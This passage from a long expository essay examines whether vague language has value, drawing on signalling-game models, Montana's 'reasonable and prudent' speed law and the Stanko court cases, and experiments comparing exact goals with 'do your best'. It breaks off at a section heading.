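After hearing "around 40", the listener doesn't know t and thinks it is equally likely to be 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40. An attendance of 40 fits all five values of t, 30 and 50 fit four each, and so on down to 0 and 80, which fit only one each. Of these 25 combinations, five have an attendance of 40, so he gives 40 a probability of 0.20. His probabilities peak at 40, as the speaker's do, but his peak is much lower.

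Égré and Spector compare the two messages using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. For each attendance figure, they divide the speaker's probability by the listener's and take the logarithm, then average these logarithms using the speaker's probabilities as weights. The result is zero if the speaker's and listener's probabilities are the same. It is 0.89 for "between 10 and 70" and 0.65 for "around 40", so the vague message is better.

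The best answer depends on the choice of measure. "Between 30 and 50" would leave out only 4% of what the speaker thinks possible, and many people in her place would say it. But the divergence is infinite whenever the listener rules out a number that the speaker has not, so this answer is infinitely bad. Égré and Spector see this as a requirement of truthfulness. The requirement is strict, since a speaker who accepted a 4% chance of being wrong could do better with the narrower range.

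Their result doesn't contradict Lipman's theorem, because their speaker can follow a fixed rule. If she always says "around 40" when she has these beliefs, her use of the vague word is precise by Lipman's definition. In a postscript to the 2025 version, Lipman accepts that he doesn't distinguish between using a word vaguely and using a vague word. He is inclined to think that words have no meaning apart from how people use them to communicate, in which case there would be no difference between the two.

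His more practical worry is that the result depends on what else the speaker may say. If she can give her probabilities outright ("64% for 40, 16% each for 30 and 50"), this precise report is at least as good as "around 40". Égré and Spector concede this, but answer that such sentences are cumbersome and that a complete theory would penalize longer messages.

On this reading, "around 40" is useful because it conveys a graded belief in two words. A new word defined to mean exactly the listener's probabilities in the last column of the table would be just as useful. English speakers get the graded belief from the phrase's open boundary, but the openness itself doesn't help the listener.

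### Speakers who may not know the word

The economists Andreas Blume and Oliver Board drop a different assumption, that speaker and listener know how many words the other has. In an example from the 2009 draft of their paper *Language Barriers*, a speaker sees a number between 0 and 1, which could again be a man's height. The listener has to guess the number, and both lose the square of the error. Every speaker can stay silent, but only some know the word "tall".

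If half of the speakers know "tall", their formulas give an equilibrium in which a speaker who knows the word uses it for heights above about 0.62. The listener guesses 0.81 when he hears it and 0.43 when he hears nothing. If he could tell that a silent speaker knew the word, he would guess 0.31, since her silence would mean that the man is not especially tall. If he could tell that she didn't know it, he would guess 0.5, since her silence would tell him nothing about the man's height. He can't tell which is the case, so his guess of 0.43 falls between the two.

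Nobody randomises in this example, and each player knows the other's rule. Even so, silence has no definite meaning as a description of height, because the speaker may not know the word "tall". If everyone knew the word, the boundary for "tall" would be 0.5. Here, a speaker who knows it raises the boundary to 0.62, because her silence already leads the listener to guess fairly high.

In the published version, *Language Barriers* (2013), Blume and Board conclude that this kind of indeterminacy is optimal for people with common interests, in the sense that it makes the best use of an imperfectly shared language. The two players in the example would still do better if every speaker knew the word. In his postscript, Lipman says that Blume and Board's model avoids his objection about stating probabilities outright, and that Égré and Spector's account of vague words seems very natural to him. He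 thinks both have made significant progress but isn't sure anyone has the definitive answer.

### A blue book and a tall thief

Listeners can also be wrong about where a speaker draws the line. *Vagueness and utility* (Rohit Parikh, 1994) shows that a word can help even then. In its example, Ann asks Bob to fetch her topology book and tells him it is blue, but they don't call quite the same books blue.

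Suppose there are 1,000 books. Ann calls 200 of them blue and so does Bob, but they agree on only 160. Bob looks through the books he considers blue first and then, if necessary, the rest. There is an 80% chance that the topology book is in his blue set, in which case he finds it after 100 books on average. Otherwise he looks through all 200 and then, on average, half of the other 800, for a total of 600. His expected search is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 600 = 200 books. If Ann had not mentioned the colour, it would have been 500.

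With these rules, knowing the colour saves time whenever Bob is more likely to call one of Ann's blue books "blue" than to call a random book "blue". Here he only has to agree with Ann on more than 40 of her 200 blue books, which is a modest requirement. In *Vague Predicates and Language Games* (1996), Parikh concludes that people usually benefit from information in vague words even though they draw the boundaries differently.

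The philosopher David Lanius (2021), in *What Is the Value of Vagueness?*, replies that this only shows that vagueness does little harm. Ann and Bob would do better if they drew the line in the same place, and in the illustration Bob would then expect to look through only 100 books. Lanius holds that vagueness is valuable only if borderline cases, or the lack of a boundary, themselves help bring about something good. It isn't enough that people do good things with words that happen to be vague.

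The computational linguist Kees van Deemter tries to meet that standard in *Vagueness Facilitates Search*. One of an emperor's 1,000 eunuchs has stolen a diamond, and a dying witness says only that the thief is tall. If the emperor takes "tall" to mean above average height, his men will search about 500 people in random order and expect to find the diamond after 250. But if the witness used the word more loosely and the thief is below average height, they will search all 500 in vain and then an average of 250 others, 750 in all. They would have done better without the clue, searching 500 people on average.

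The emperor can shorten the search by recognising borderline cases. Van Deemter supposes that 100 of the eunuchs are definitely tall, 400 are doubtful and 500 are definitely not tall, and that the thief is equally likely to be in either of the first two groups. If the searchers start with the 100, half the time they find the thief there, after an average of 50 searches. Otherwise they search all 100 and then an average of 200 more. The overall average is 175 searches, compared with 250 for searching the same 500 men in random order. Van Deemter's best strategy is to line the men up by height and start with the tallest, which works if a taller man is always more likely to be called tall.

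This comparison makes the vague word look more useful than it is. Suppose every man was equally suspect before the witness spoke. Van Deemter's figures then imply that the witness would call a doubtful man tall only a quarter as often as a definitely tall one, so "tall" covers the equivalent of at most 200 men. If the witness and the emperor had agreed to use "tall" for exactly the 200 tallest, the men would have needed only about 100 searches. We would expect this result from Lipman's theorem.

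Van Deemter replies to Lipman that no such agreement is possible. People's eyes differ in which colours they can tell apart, and speakers disagree about when evening begins. Lipman assumes that the listener knows the speaker's rule, but van Deemter thinks that in practice the listener never quite does. The argument is therefore less about which language would be best than about how to interpret someone else's word when you don't know where she draws the line.

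Lanius also objects that the emperor benefits from the gradability of "tall", meaning that one man can be taller than another. An invented word "tall*" that applied only above exactly 170 cm would have no borderline cases, but the emperor could still line the men up from tallest* to least tall*. Van Deemter considers a similar objection in his paper and replies that someone who searches beyond his own cut-off, because others may draw theirs elsewhere, already understands the word as vague.

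Lanius seems right that the line-up needs only an order of heights. Van Deemter is right that an emperor who trusted his own cut-off completely would have no reason to continue down the line in order. The emperor keeps searching in order because he is unsure where the witness drew his line, and he could be just as unsure if the witness had a sharp cut-off in mind. Similarly, the friend looking for a cheap hotel near the station can sort the nearby hotels by price and work upwards without ever deciding where "cheap" ends.

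### When the speaker and listener want different things

Lipman's theorem depends on shared interests, and without them a vague language can beat a precise one. De Jaegher and van Rooij, in *Strategic Vagueness, and appropriate contexts*, explain this with a game between Romeo and Juliet. Juliet is equally likely to love Romeo or to be merely fond of him, and only she knows which. Romeo can act as a lover, act as a friend, or hedge. In the table, Juliet's payoff comes first and Romeo's second.

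| | Romeo acts as a lover | Romeo acts as a friend | Romeo hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juliet loves him | 3, 3 | 1, 0 | 0, 2 |
| Juliet is fond of him | 1, 0 | 0, 3 | −1, 2 |

Juliet wants Romeo to act as a lover whether she loves him or is merely fond of him. If he always believed "I love you", she would say it in both cases, and he would soon learn to ignore it. He would then hedge, which gives him 2 and her −0.5 on average. So no fixed, honest use of the two phrases is stable.

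Juliet can say "I love you" whenever she loves Romeo, and half the time when she doesn't. Romeo believes her when she says "I like you", but when he hears "I love you" he acts as a lover half the time and hedges the other half. This is an equilibrium, because neither can gain by changing alone. The imprecise use of "I love you" raises Juliet's average payoff to 0.75 and Romeo's to 2.25.

De Jaegher and van Rooij find this equilibrium unsatisfactory, because each player is indifferent between two options and mixes them in the proportion that keeps the other indifferent too. They look instead at messages that sometimes get lost or garbled, like a note sent by an unreliable carrier pigeon. At some levels of unreliability, Juliet strictly prefers to be honest and Romeo strictly prefers to believe what he receives. Romeo has to know that the pigeon is unreliable, and Juliet must not be able to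 control what gets through, or she could pretend to use the pigeon while making sure that "I love you" always arrived.

In *Intentional Vagueness*, Blume and Board (2008) found that speakers may deliberately add vagueness to a language that is already noisy. In their model, a speaker chooses a message between 0 and 1, the listener receives a distorted version of it, and the speaker wants the listener to act as though the truth were higher than it is. In one case, a speaker whose true value is 0 sends about 0.26, which the listener is more likely to confuse with the message of a speaker whose value is 1. In the equilibria that they consider stable, this deliberate vagueness grows with the conflict of interest between speaker and listener. Their real-life examples include flirting and central banking, where Alan Greenspan, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, joked that he had "learned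 to mumble with great incoherence".

De Jaegher and van Rooij admit that they find it very difficult to identify anything in ordinary speech that works like the pigeon. Their best candidate is irony, as when a Juliet in love calls Romeo a "dreadful guy" and he might take her literally, but they concede that this is closer to ambiguity. They find it more plausible that a speaker's words depend on her circumstances, which the listener knows only imperfectly. Juliet might say "I love you" because she loves Romeo or because she has just had an excellent evening, and Romeo can only guess how much she enjoyed it.

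## Montana's "reasonable and prudent" speed law

A driver who misjudges a vague law can be fined or jailed, whereas Lipman's speaker and listener lose only a payoff when a vague word fails them. She also can't ask the legislature what it meant. Montana drivers were in this position from late 1995, when Congress repealed the national speed limit, until May 1999, because the state had no numerical daytime limit on its open highways. They had to drive in a "careful and prudent manner" and at a speed "no greater than is reasonable and proper under the conditions", taking into account things like traffic, brakes, the road surface and the view ahead. People usually called the rule "reasonable and prudent".

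The legislature passed this "basic rule" in 1955. On a dry, straight, empty highway, 50 mph was clearly reasonable and 150 mph clearly wasn't, but the answer was unclear for a wide range of speeds in between.

### Eighty-five miles an hour on Highway 200

At about eight o'clock on a Sunday morning in March 1996, a highway patrol officer followed a nearly new Camaro for eight miles along Montana Highway 200. The car held a steady 85 mph. The road was bare and dry, and the officer saw only a couple of oncoming vehicles, but the road was narrow and hilly, with no shoulders and occasional bumps where freezing ground had lifted the surface. He stopped the driver, a cattle buyer named Rudy Stanko, and ticketed him. He found no fault with Stanko's driving except the speed.

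Stanko testified that he drove 50,000 miles a year and had never had an accident. Two successive juries convicted him. In December 1998 the Montana Supreme Court, in *State v. Stanko*, reversed the conviction by four votes to three and struck down the part of the law that dealt with speed.

### Fair notice and 190 officers

American courts can declare a criminal law "void for vagueness". The doctrine is meant to give people fair warning of what is illegal and to stop police, prosecutors and juries from following their personal preferences. An early example, which the U.S. Supreme Court discussed in 1926, was a wartime law that punished merchants for "unjust or unreasonable" charges. The doctrine's critics include Justice Clarence Thomas, who, according to *Vagueness as Impossibility*, has suggested that it has little connection to the text or history of the Constitution.

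The four judges in the majority thought Montana's rule failed on both counts. The officer considered 85 mph too fast but gave no opinion on what speed would have been reasonable. A judge asked the state's attorney general what speed would certainly be legal for a new car on a dry road, on a clear day with light traffic. He named no speed and said it depended on the place and the officer's discretion.

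The attorney general said that about 190 officers patrolled the roads, each using their own judgment to enforce the law. The legislature had listed the factors that mattered but hadn't said how to weigh them. The judges thought that finding a reasonable speed for Stanko's road would mean calculating sight and stopping distances, which is a job for highway engineers. They said the state could still punish reckless or careless driving, but it couldn't punish anyone for speed alone without saying at what speed the offence began.

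The attorney general's answer made the rule look worse than it was. He could have named a clearly reasonable speed without knowing exactly where "reasonable" ended. Answering 55 mph would have given the judge a definite example, though it would not have told a driver whether she could do 80.

### What the dissenters thought

Chief Justice J. A. Turnage argued that other drivers had apparently understood the law for 43 years. But for about half of that time a national numerical speed limit had also applied, so few drivers had needed to decide for themselves the highest speed that was "reasonable."

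Justice Jim Regnier, dissenting in *State v. Stanko*, had a better argument, and another judge joined him. It rested on the established principle that a person whose conduct a law clearly covers cannot complain that it is vague for other people. Regnier thought 85 mph was clearly unreasonable on a road with steep hills, sharp curves and side roads that ranchers used for hauling hay. The officer had testified that Stanko couldn't have stopped for an obstruction just over the crest of a hill. The judges therefore disagreed about whether Stanko's speed was a borderline case.

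A rough calculation supports Regnier. The officer had followed 249 to 374 feet behind Stanko without losing sight of him, and the majority inferred that the view ahead was clear for at least that far. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard on a dry road, at 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity, needs about 530 feet to stop from 85 mph. To stop within 374 feet, she could go no faster than about 68 mph. The calculation doesn't prove that Stanko was driving dangerously, because nobody measured the view from his seat and he may have been able to see much farther.

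### The tickets at 102, 117 and 121 mph

Press accounts of the faster tickets are unreliable. The Christian Science Monitor's *Montanans may put on the brakes, after all* reported that Stanko was arrested at 102, 117 and 121 mph, and implied that he won all three appeals. The columnist Kellyn Brown, in *The Legendary Montanabahn*, listed the same speeds but correctly reported that Stanko lost his appeals over the two highest, and joked that 102 mph was apparently reasonable. The court's opinions show that the 102 mph ticket belonged to a different driver.

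| Driver and road | Speed | Charge | Result on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanko, Highway 200 | 85 mph | Breaking the basic rule | Conviction reversed, 4–3 |
| Stanko, U.S. 87, August 1996 | 117 mph | Reckless driving | Conviction upheld, 7–0 |
| Stanko, U.S. 87, October 1996 | 121 mph | Reckless driving | Conviction upheld, 7–0 |
| John Leuchtman, Interstate 15 | 102 mph | Breaking the basic rule | Conviction reversed, 6–1 |

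The Montana Supreme Court decided the reckless-driving appeals in its second *State v. Stanko* (1998), one day after it struck down the basic rule. In both cases, officers had clocked Stanko coming over the crest of a hill on a narrow road. He got a $250 fine for each offence and jail terms of 30 and 120 days, to run at the same time.

The definition of reckless driving, "willful or wanton disregard for the safety of persons or property", also contains no figures. Stanko complained that the two officers had different thresholds. One said that speeds over 110 mph would warrant a reckless-driving citation, and the other said that speeds nearing 120 would be unreasonable. The court held that a law isn't void just because marginal offences are hard to classify, and that Stanko could reasonably have understood that his own conduct was illegal. The two laws were treated differently largely because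 the judges considered the reckless-driving wording only as it applied to Stanko at 117 mph on that hill, whereas a day earlier they had considered the basic rule as a whole.

Two judges who had voted to strike down the basic rule agreed with the result but objected to a remark that extreme speed alone might be reckless. They asked what speed would count as reckless, writing that motorists "are entitled to know!"

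A week after the first decision, the Montana Supreme Court reversed Leuchtman's conviction for driving 102 mph in *State v. Leuchtman* (1998), because it had already struck down the law he was accused of breaking. The court expressly declined to decide whether the law had been vague in his case, and it did not hold that 102 mph was reasonable.

### Did more people die?

According to The Christian Science Monitor, 215 people died in highway accidents in Montana in 1995, almost all of them while the old numeric limit was in force. Over the next three years, the totals were 198, 261 and at least 223, an average of about 227, which is 6% more than in 1995.

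These figures prove little. Deaths were lowest in 1996 and highest in 1997, though the basic rule was the same in both years. In a state with around 215 road deaths a year, chance alone typically moves the count by 15 or so, and by more if several people die in one crash. The totals also don't separate daytime deaths on open highways from deaths at night, when a numeric limit still applied. A Montana State University study found no major correlation between rising speeds and either deaths or accident rates per mile. Brown reports that, years later, the highway patrol's data specialist said it was unclear whether higher speeds had caused any of the fatal accidents.

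Studies commissioned by the Montana Highway Patrol found that average speeds were still climbing in 1998. The patrol's chief, Colonel Craig Reap, said some tourists came to Montana solely to see how fast they could legally drive. He also said most motorists instinctively drove reasonably, and that the people who got tickets had typically been driving much faster than the traffic around them.

### A number with the old words underneath

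When Montana brought back numeric limits in May 1999, it also kept the vague duty. The Montana Code Annotated's *Speed restrictions* (2023) sets the usual maximum at 80 mph on rural interstates, and at 70 mph by day and 65 mph by night on most other highways. Drivers must go slower whenever traffic, visibility, weather or the state of the road makes a lower speed "reasonable and prudent". Driving 70 mph on a two-lane highway is therefore legal on a dry July day but probably illegal in an ice storm.

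The numerical limits resolve the question that the attorney general couldn't answer. On a clear day with no special hazard, a driver can go at the posted limit without worrying about an officer's judgment. In the ice storm she is no better informed than Stanko was, because the code still doesn't specify how to weigh the conditions. But she knows that she has to slow down, and she can be cautious, though she may arrive late.

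Ohio once combined a figure with a vague standard differently. According to *Eshner v. City of Lakewood* (1929), the state forbade speeds greater than "reasonable and proper", and treated anything over 15 mph in the closely built-up parts of a town, or 25 mph in its other parts, as *prima facie* evidence of an offence. Exceeding those speeds therefore counted against a driver unless she could show that her speed was reasonable in the circumstances. Lakewood made 25 mph an absolute limit, and the court found that this conflicted with state law.

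### The cost of writing and the cost of applying

Lawyers call a command like "no faster than 70 mph" a rule and one like "drive at a reasonable speed" a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), by the law professor Louis Kaplow, distinguishes them by when officials decide what the law requires. Officials decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court decides what a standard requires afterwards, when it judges what somebody did.

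A rule usually takes more work to write than a standard, but less to apply. Engineers have to survey a road to set a good speed limit. Without a numeric limit, every driver has to work out a safe speed and guess whether an officer would agree, and then the officer and perhaps a jury have to judge the speed for themselves.

Whether a numeric speed limit is worth setting depends on how often drivers would use it. Suppose a survey and signs cost $20,000, and choosing a speed without a sign takes extra attention and worry worth ten cents per trip. The signs recover their cost after 200,000 trips, which takes about 13 months on a road with 500 cars a day and 27 years on a ranch road with 20. Similarly, the traveller can just ask her friend for "a cheap hotel" because he will book only one room, and working out an exact limit may not be worth her trouble. A company that books thousands of rooms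 a year has good reason to set a figure.

Kaplow adds that when people can learn what a rule requires more easily than they can predict what a standard will require, their conduct is more likely to reflect the rule. So a standard that describes ideal driving perfectly could still lead to worse driving than a cruder posted limit.

*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) also explains that the amount of detail in a law is a separate choice. A rule can set one speed limit for the whole state or a different limit for every curve and type of weather. People often complain that rules prohibit harmless conduct, such as driving 75 mph on an empty road in perfect weather. Much of that complaint is about too little detail, and a more detailed rule would remove some of it.

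### A law that asks drivers to think

Kaplow's comparison treats the driver's thinking as a burden, but the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2011), in *Vagueness and the Guidance of Action*, sees it as a way for the law to guide people. His main example is *State v. Schaeffer*, a 1917 case in which Ohio's highest court upheld a law against driving faster than was reasonable. The Ohio Court of Appeals (1921) relied on that case when a driver who had killed a man argued that the law was too indefinite. Courts in other states were divided on such laws. Georgia's highest court, for example, decided in 1921 that "reasonable and safe" was too indefinite to make anyone a criminal.

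Waldron argues that people can follow a law in more than one way, so a standard can guide drivers without giving them a number. This is his reply to the usual objection that a standard gives drivers hardly any guidance. A driver who sees "70" checks her speedometer, while one who has to go at a reasonable speed looks at the rain, the traffic and the children by the road, and decides what they require of her. The standard guides her by directing her reasoning to the right things, and Waldron thinks this respects her dignity and her capacity to act for herself as much as a rule does.

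Reason's *I Can't Drive 65* quotes the writer Walter Kirn, who felt flattered by Montana's invitation to use his judgment and drove "more consciously than I ever had". When the state set a limit of 75 mph, he treated it as a minimum, even in the rain. His account shows that Waldron's kind of guidance can work, but Reap's tourists drove under the same law. State Senator Barry Stang, who had opposed bringing back numeric limits in 1997, changed his mind after what he called "two years on the road with crazies out there".

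Waldron himself later described the main weakness of such laws in *Clarity, Thoughtfulness, and the Rule of Law* (2016). Drivers apply the standard first and officials apply it again afterwards, and it may be hard to make the two agree. Words like "reasonable" work best where there is good reason to expect agreement. All seven judges agreed with the officer about driving 117 mph over a blind crest, but the judges were split over 85 mph on Highway 200.

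### Vagueness or generality?

Waldron also says that the indeterminacy of "reasonable" isn't vagueness in the philosophers' sense. It is therefore unclear whether such laws are useful because they have borderline cases or only because they are general, with a few words covering many situations.

The philosopher Roy Sorensen has argued that vagueness has no function in law. He disputes the common view that vague words usefully leave hard cases to judges, who will know more when a case arises. In his view, this helps only if the judge can find the answer. If a case is hard because nobody has measured the hill yet, an investigation will settle it. In a true borderline case, no investigation can show whether the speed was reasonable, so a judge who has to rule on it must claim to have found an answer that does not exist.

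The stopping-distance calculation supports part of his argument. If Montana had required drivers to be able to stop within the distance they could see, the speed limit would have adapted to rain, brakes, hills and darkness, as "reasonable" does, but it would have been fairly sharp at every point on every road. The flexibility that people admire in "reasonable" therefore doesn't require borderline cases. Lanius, who made the same kind of point about the emperor's line-up, also doubts that vagueness itself has the benefits people credit it with.

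The legal philosopher Timothy Endicott defends vague laws by arguing that precise ones can be arbitrary. In one of his examples, a child neglect law that listed the exact ages and hours for which parents may leave a child alone would punish some careful parents and miss some cruel ones. The stopping-distance requirement has the same defect, because a driver can satisfy it while passing inches from a cyclist. No one has found a formula that covers everything a reasonable driver considers, so in practice the choice may be between vague words and a bad formula. Sorensen could accept this and still say that the borderline cases are an unwanted side effect of the flexible wording.

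Hrafn Asgeirsson, another philosopher of law, takes a position between them. He agrees that people credit vagueness with benefits that have other sources. "Reasonable", for example, fits so many situations because it combines several considerations with no fixed way of weighing them against each other. But he thinks legislators sometimes do better to pass a vague law and leave borderline cases to the courts than to work out a more precise one. Here the vagueness itself is useful, because legislators avoid the work of drawing a line through cases that may never come up.

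I find Asgeirsson's argument the most convincing of these, though the benefit he describes is saved effort, which makes vagueness useful but not valuable in itself. The saving also shrinks as borderline cases become more common. Montana's legislators avoided choosing a number, and Stanko went through two trials and an appeal over a speed whose legality they had never settled.

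## "Do your best" compared with an exact target

When Montana posted a limit of 75 mph, Walter Kirn treated it as a speed to reach. Psychologists have studied how numbers affect effort since the 1960s, mostly using targets rather than limits. Their best-known finding is that people with a hard, exact target usually get more done than people told to "do your best". This is the main scientific support for the advice to set specific goals, but the classic experiments varied more than how exact the goal was.

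### What an effect of 0.44 means

The psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham presented this research as goal-setting theory in 1990. In a typical experiment, people do a simple task such as arithmetic or listing uses for an object. The experimenter gives one group an exact target that only about one person in ten can reach, and tells the other group to do their best. *Building a Practically Useful Theory of Goal Setting and Task Motivation* (2002) cites several meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. In these, the groups with an exact target did better by 0.42 to 0.80 standard deviations on average.

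Such figures are effect sizes, which are the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals differ. Suppose people told to do their best fold 100 leaflets an hour on average, with a standard deviation of 20, so that about two-thirds of them fold between 80 and 120. If a group with a target averages 109, the effect size is 9/20, or 0.45. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.42 means that the average person with a target does better than 66% of people without one, and an effect size of 0.80 means that they do better than 79%.

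Mento, Steel and Karren (1987), in *A Meta-Analytic Study of the Effects of Goal Setting on Task Performance*, pooled 49 studies published from 1966 to 1984 and found an effect of 0.44 standard deviations. They translated this into about 8.9% more output, which implies a standard deviation of about 20% of the average, as in the leaflet example. They thought the benefits of hard and specific goals deserved serious consideration as a scientific law.

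*Unique Effects of Goal Setting on Behavior Change* (Epton, Currie and Armitage, 2017), a later review, gives a smaller estimate. It included only randomised experiments and searched for unpublished theses as well as journal articles. Across 141 papers and 16,523 participants, setting a goal had an effect of 0.34. About two-thirds of the comparison groups had been told to do their best. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished, but the effect was still 0.38 in studies with at least 35 people per group. The advantage therefore seems real but moderate, though two-thirds of the comparisons used university students and nearly half involved mental tasks such as mazes.

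### Hard, exact and well informed

A target that only one person in ten can reach is both exact and hard. Mento and colleagues treated specificity and difficulty as a single variable because the studies had changed both together. Difficulty also matters on its own, since hard goals led to better performance than easy ones in their separate analysis of 70 studies, with an effect size of 0.58. Locke and Latham agree that a specific goal doesn't necessarily lead to high performance, because it can be easy.

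Locke and Latham argue that people told to "do your best" settle for less than they could achieve because many different scores could count as their best. In their account, people give themselves the benefit of the doubt and choose an easy standard, even though the instruction, taken literally, sets the hardest possible goal.

Kuljanin (2008) also points out, in *Disentangling the Effects of Goal Difficulty and Specificity*, that people with a target usually saw their scores as they went along, while people told to do their best usually saw no scores, or saw scores from rounds of different lengths, which they couldn't easily compare. Locke recommended this because people told to do their best may start setting exact targets for themselves if they can follow their scores.

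The precaution makes sense for an experimenter who wants to know what a purely vague goal does. But a runner or a salesperson told to do their best can normally see how they are doing, so the experiments may exaggerate how much loose wording hurts performance in ordinary life, though it isn't clear by how much. Mento and colleagues found that hard, exact goals worked much better with feedback than without it, by 0.87. Yet Epton and colleagues found that goals combined with feedback had no effect in the 25 comparisons where they could test this.

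An exact target also carries information. Someone asked to list twelve uses for a brick learns that twelve is possible, which she might not have guessed. As with the traveller who says "under €80", part of the benefit may come from what the listener learns from the number, not from having an exact cutoff.

### Separating exactness from difficulty

In *Separating the effects of goal specificity from goal level*, Locke, Chah and colleagues (1989) varied the exactness of goals separately from their difficulty to find out what exactness does alone. Both of their experiments had three levels of difficulty and three of exactness.

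In the first experiment, people pressed a key when they saw a red light. One group got vague instructions to respond as fast as possible, moderately fast or slowly. A second group got ranges of reaction times, and a third got exact times. Each group had 16 people, who all tried all three speeds. The exact fast time was one that only the quickest tenth of the "as fast as possible" responses had matched. Exact times made people's results more alike, but their advantage in speed over "as fast as possible" was only marginally significant.

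In the second experiment, students listed improvements to their university's business programme. Some got a loose request, such as one for a large number of improvements, and others had to list exactly two, three or four. The researchers set the highest exact target at the average number listed by students who had been asked for a large number. The exact targets were therefore no harder than what people did anyway, and their advantage disappeared. Students with the loose request listed slightly more improvements, though the difference could easily have been due to chance.

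Locke and colleagues concluded that making a goal more exact reduces the variation in results but does not by itself raise their level. If a professor asks students to list "a large number" of ideas, one might list three and another eight, while "exactly four" means the same to both. The exact number helps her read and compare forty lists, but she loses four ideas from the student who had eight.

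Kuljanin doubts that the reaction-time experiment measured difficulty properly. Pressing a key exactly 0.5 seconds after a light may be harder than pressing it after 0.3 seconds, because someone aiming for a slow time can miss by being early or late. Results varied more at the slower speeds, so it is hard to separate the effect of the wording from the difficulty of judging time. The listing experiment avoids this problem, but students produced so few answers that their results could not differ much.

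### 1,700 points or "a high score"

Kuljanin ran a larger test with 526 psychology students, who played a radar simulation for ten rounds of four minutes. They gained 100 points for a correct decision and lost 100 for an incorrect one. In a pilot study, a score of 1,700 had marked the top tenth of players and 800 the bottom tenth, so he used these as his hard and easy targets. He gave each student one of four instructions:

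| | Loose | Exact |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | "get a high score" | "get a score of 1700 points" |
| Easy | "get a low score" | "get a score of 800 points" |

Unlike the groups in most earlier experiments, all the students saw their scores after every round.

The students with the target of 1,700 did no better than those told to get a high score, although goal-setting theory predicts that they would do best. With about 130 students on each side of the comparison, the experiment would very probably have detected an advantage of 0.44. More surprisingly, the students with the target of 800 did about as well as both. Only those told to get a low score did clearly worse.

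Kuljanin suggests that students treated 800 points as a mark to pass. The instruction gave an exact number but didn't specify whether it meant "exactly 800" or "at least 800". The students listing improvements had been told "exactly" and may have stopped when they reached their number. Whether people stop at the goal can affect the results of a whole field. Mento and colleagues excluded several studies that had told people with easy goals to stop on reaching them, because that instruction could make hard goals look more effective than they are.

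As in the earlier experiments, exact targets narrowed the spread of scores, but the whole difference came from the two easy goals. The spread was about the same for "1700 points" and "a high score". A likely reason is that students can disagree widely about what counts as a low score. They don't need to agree on where "high" begins, because any extra point brings them closer, much as van Deemter's emperor could line up his suspects by height without a cut-off for "tall".

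Half of the students also saw a table of other players' scores. These students set themselves higher goals, averaging 1,490 points compared with 1,321, and scored somewhat higher. This fits the idea that targets help partly by showing people what is achievable.

This is one master's thesis, and its results differ from those of the listing experiment, in which higher exact targets produced longer lists. Kuljanin also removed 46 students who he thought had ignored their instructions, 31 of whom had an easy goal. "Get a low score" is also an odd request. The comparison between the two hard goals matters more in practice and is less open to these objections.

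### Exercise without a number

Health organisations have been especially keen on exact goals, such as 10,000 steps a day or the World Health Organization's 150 minutes of moderate activity a week. Many programmes teach "SMART" goals, usually meaning specific, measurable, achievable, realistic and time-bound. According to *The (over)use of SMART goals for physical activity promotion* (2022), the acronym isn't based on scientific theory and isn't consistent with the evidence.

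*Updating goal-setting theory in physical activity promotion* (2020) summarises a 2016 meta-analysis of 45 studies by McEwan and colleagues. Programmes that included goal setting increased physical activity, with an effect size of 0.55, whether the goals were exact or as vague as "be more active". McEwan and colleagues suggested that vague goals may even have helped, because most participants weren't active enough at the start and were still learning how to be. The meta-analysis covered only results at the end of each programme, so it can't show which kind of goal keeps people active a year later.

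Sport shows a similar pattern. *The performance and psychological effects of goal setting in sport* (2024) covers 27 studies and gives an effect of 0.37 for specific goals and 0.72 for non-specific ones. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so it doesn't show that vague goals work better. What the goal was about seems to have mattered more. Goals about technique or strategy had an effect of 1.36, compared with 0.44 for goals about a personal standard, such as a time, and 0.09 for goals about winning. These figures come from studies with different athletes and tasks, so any comparison between them is rough.

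A fairer test gives the same task to people with different goals. In *The potential benefits of nonspecific goals in physical activity promotion* (Swann, Schweickle and colleagues, 2022), 82 healthy adults walked as far as they could in six minutes, three times. After the first attempt, four groups received different goals: a SMART goal, "do your best", "as well as possible", or an open goal, which invites people to see how far they can go. A fifth group received the original instructions again. All four groups with goals walked further than the fifth, with no significant difference among the four. People with open goals were more interested than the fifth group in repeating the session and in taking up an exercise programme.

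With about 16 people in each group, though, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. A simple comparison of groups that size would detect an effect of 0.44 less than a quarter of the time, although adjusting for each walker's first attempt improves the odds. Also, everyone knows what it means to do well at a six-minute walk.

Hawkins, Swann and Jackman (2025), in *The effects of open and SMART goals on physical activity*, followed 60 adults for a baseline week and then a week with a SMART goal, an open goal or no assigned goal. Neither kind of goal had a significant effect on how active people were. But people who had not been active enough before enjoyed themselves more and felt more confident with an open goal than with a SMART one, while people who were already active enjoyed the SMART goal more. In interviews, 16 of the less active participants said open goals involved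 less pressure. The experiment was too short and small to show whether enjoyment eventually leads to more exercise.

### When an exact target gets in the way

Locke and Latham have themselves warned since 1991 that hard, exact goals can reduce performance early in learning a new and complex task. Someone who doesn't yet know how to do the task has to find a method, and watching the score takes attention away from that search. This is consistent with a 1987 meta-analysis cited by Kuljanin, in which hard, exact goals beat vague ones by 0.77 on simple tasks but by only 0.41 on complex ones.

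Dawn Winters and Latham tested a remedy in 1996. They compared the usual kind of target, a performance goal, with a learning goal, which is to find a set number of methods for doing the task, such as discovering and using four shortcuts for drawing up a schedule. People new to a complex task did worse with a performance goal than when told to do their best, and they did best with a learning goal. The two goals were equally exact, so the performance goal held people back because it set a score before they had a method, not because it was exact.

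*Updating goal-setting theory in physical activity promotion* applies this to exercise and argues that 10,000 steps may suit people who are already active, while beginners may need a learning goal. A beginner might look for three times in the week when she could walk instead of driving. The argument depends on whether becoming active counts as a complex task. Nearly everyone can walk, but fitting a walk into a working day for months takes some planning.

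### "Goals Gone Wild"

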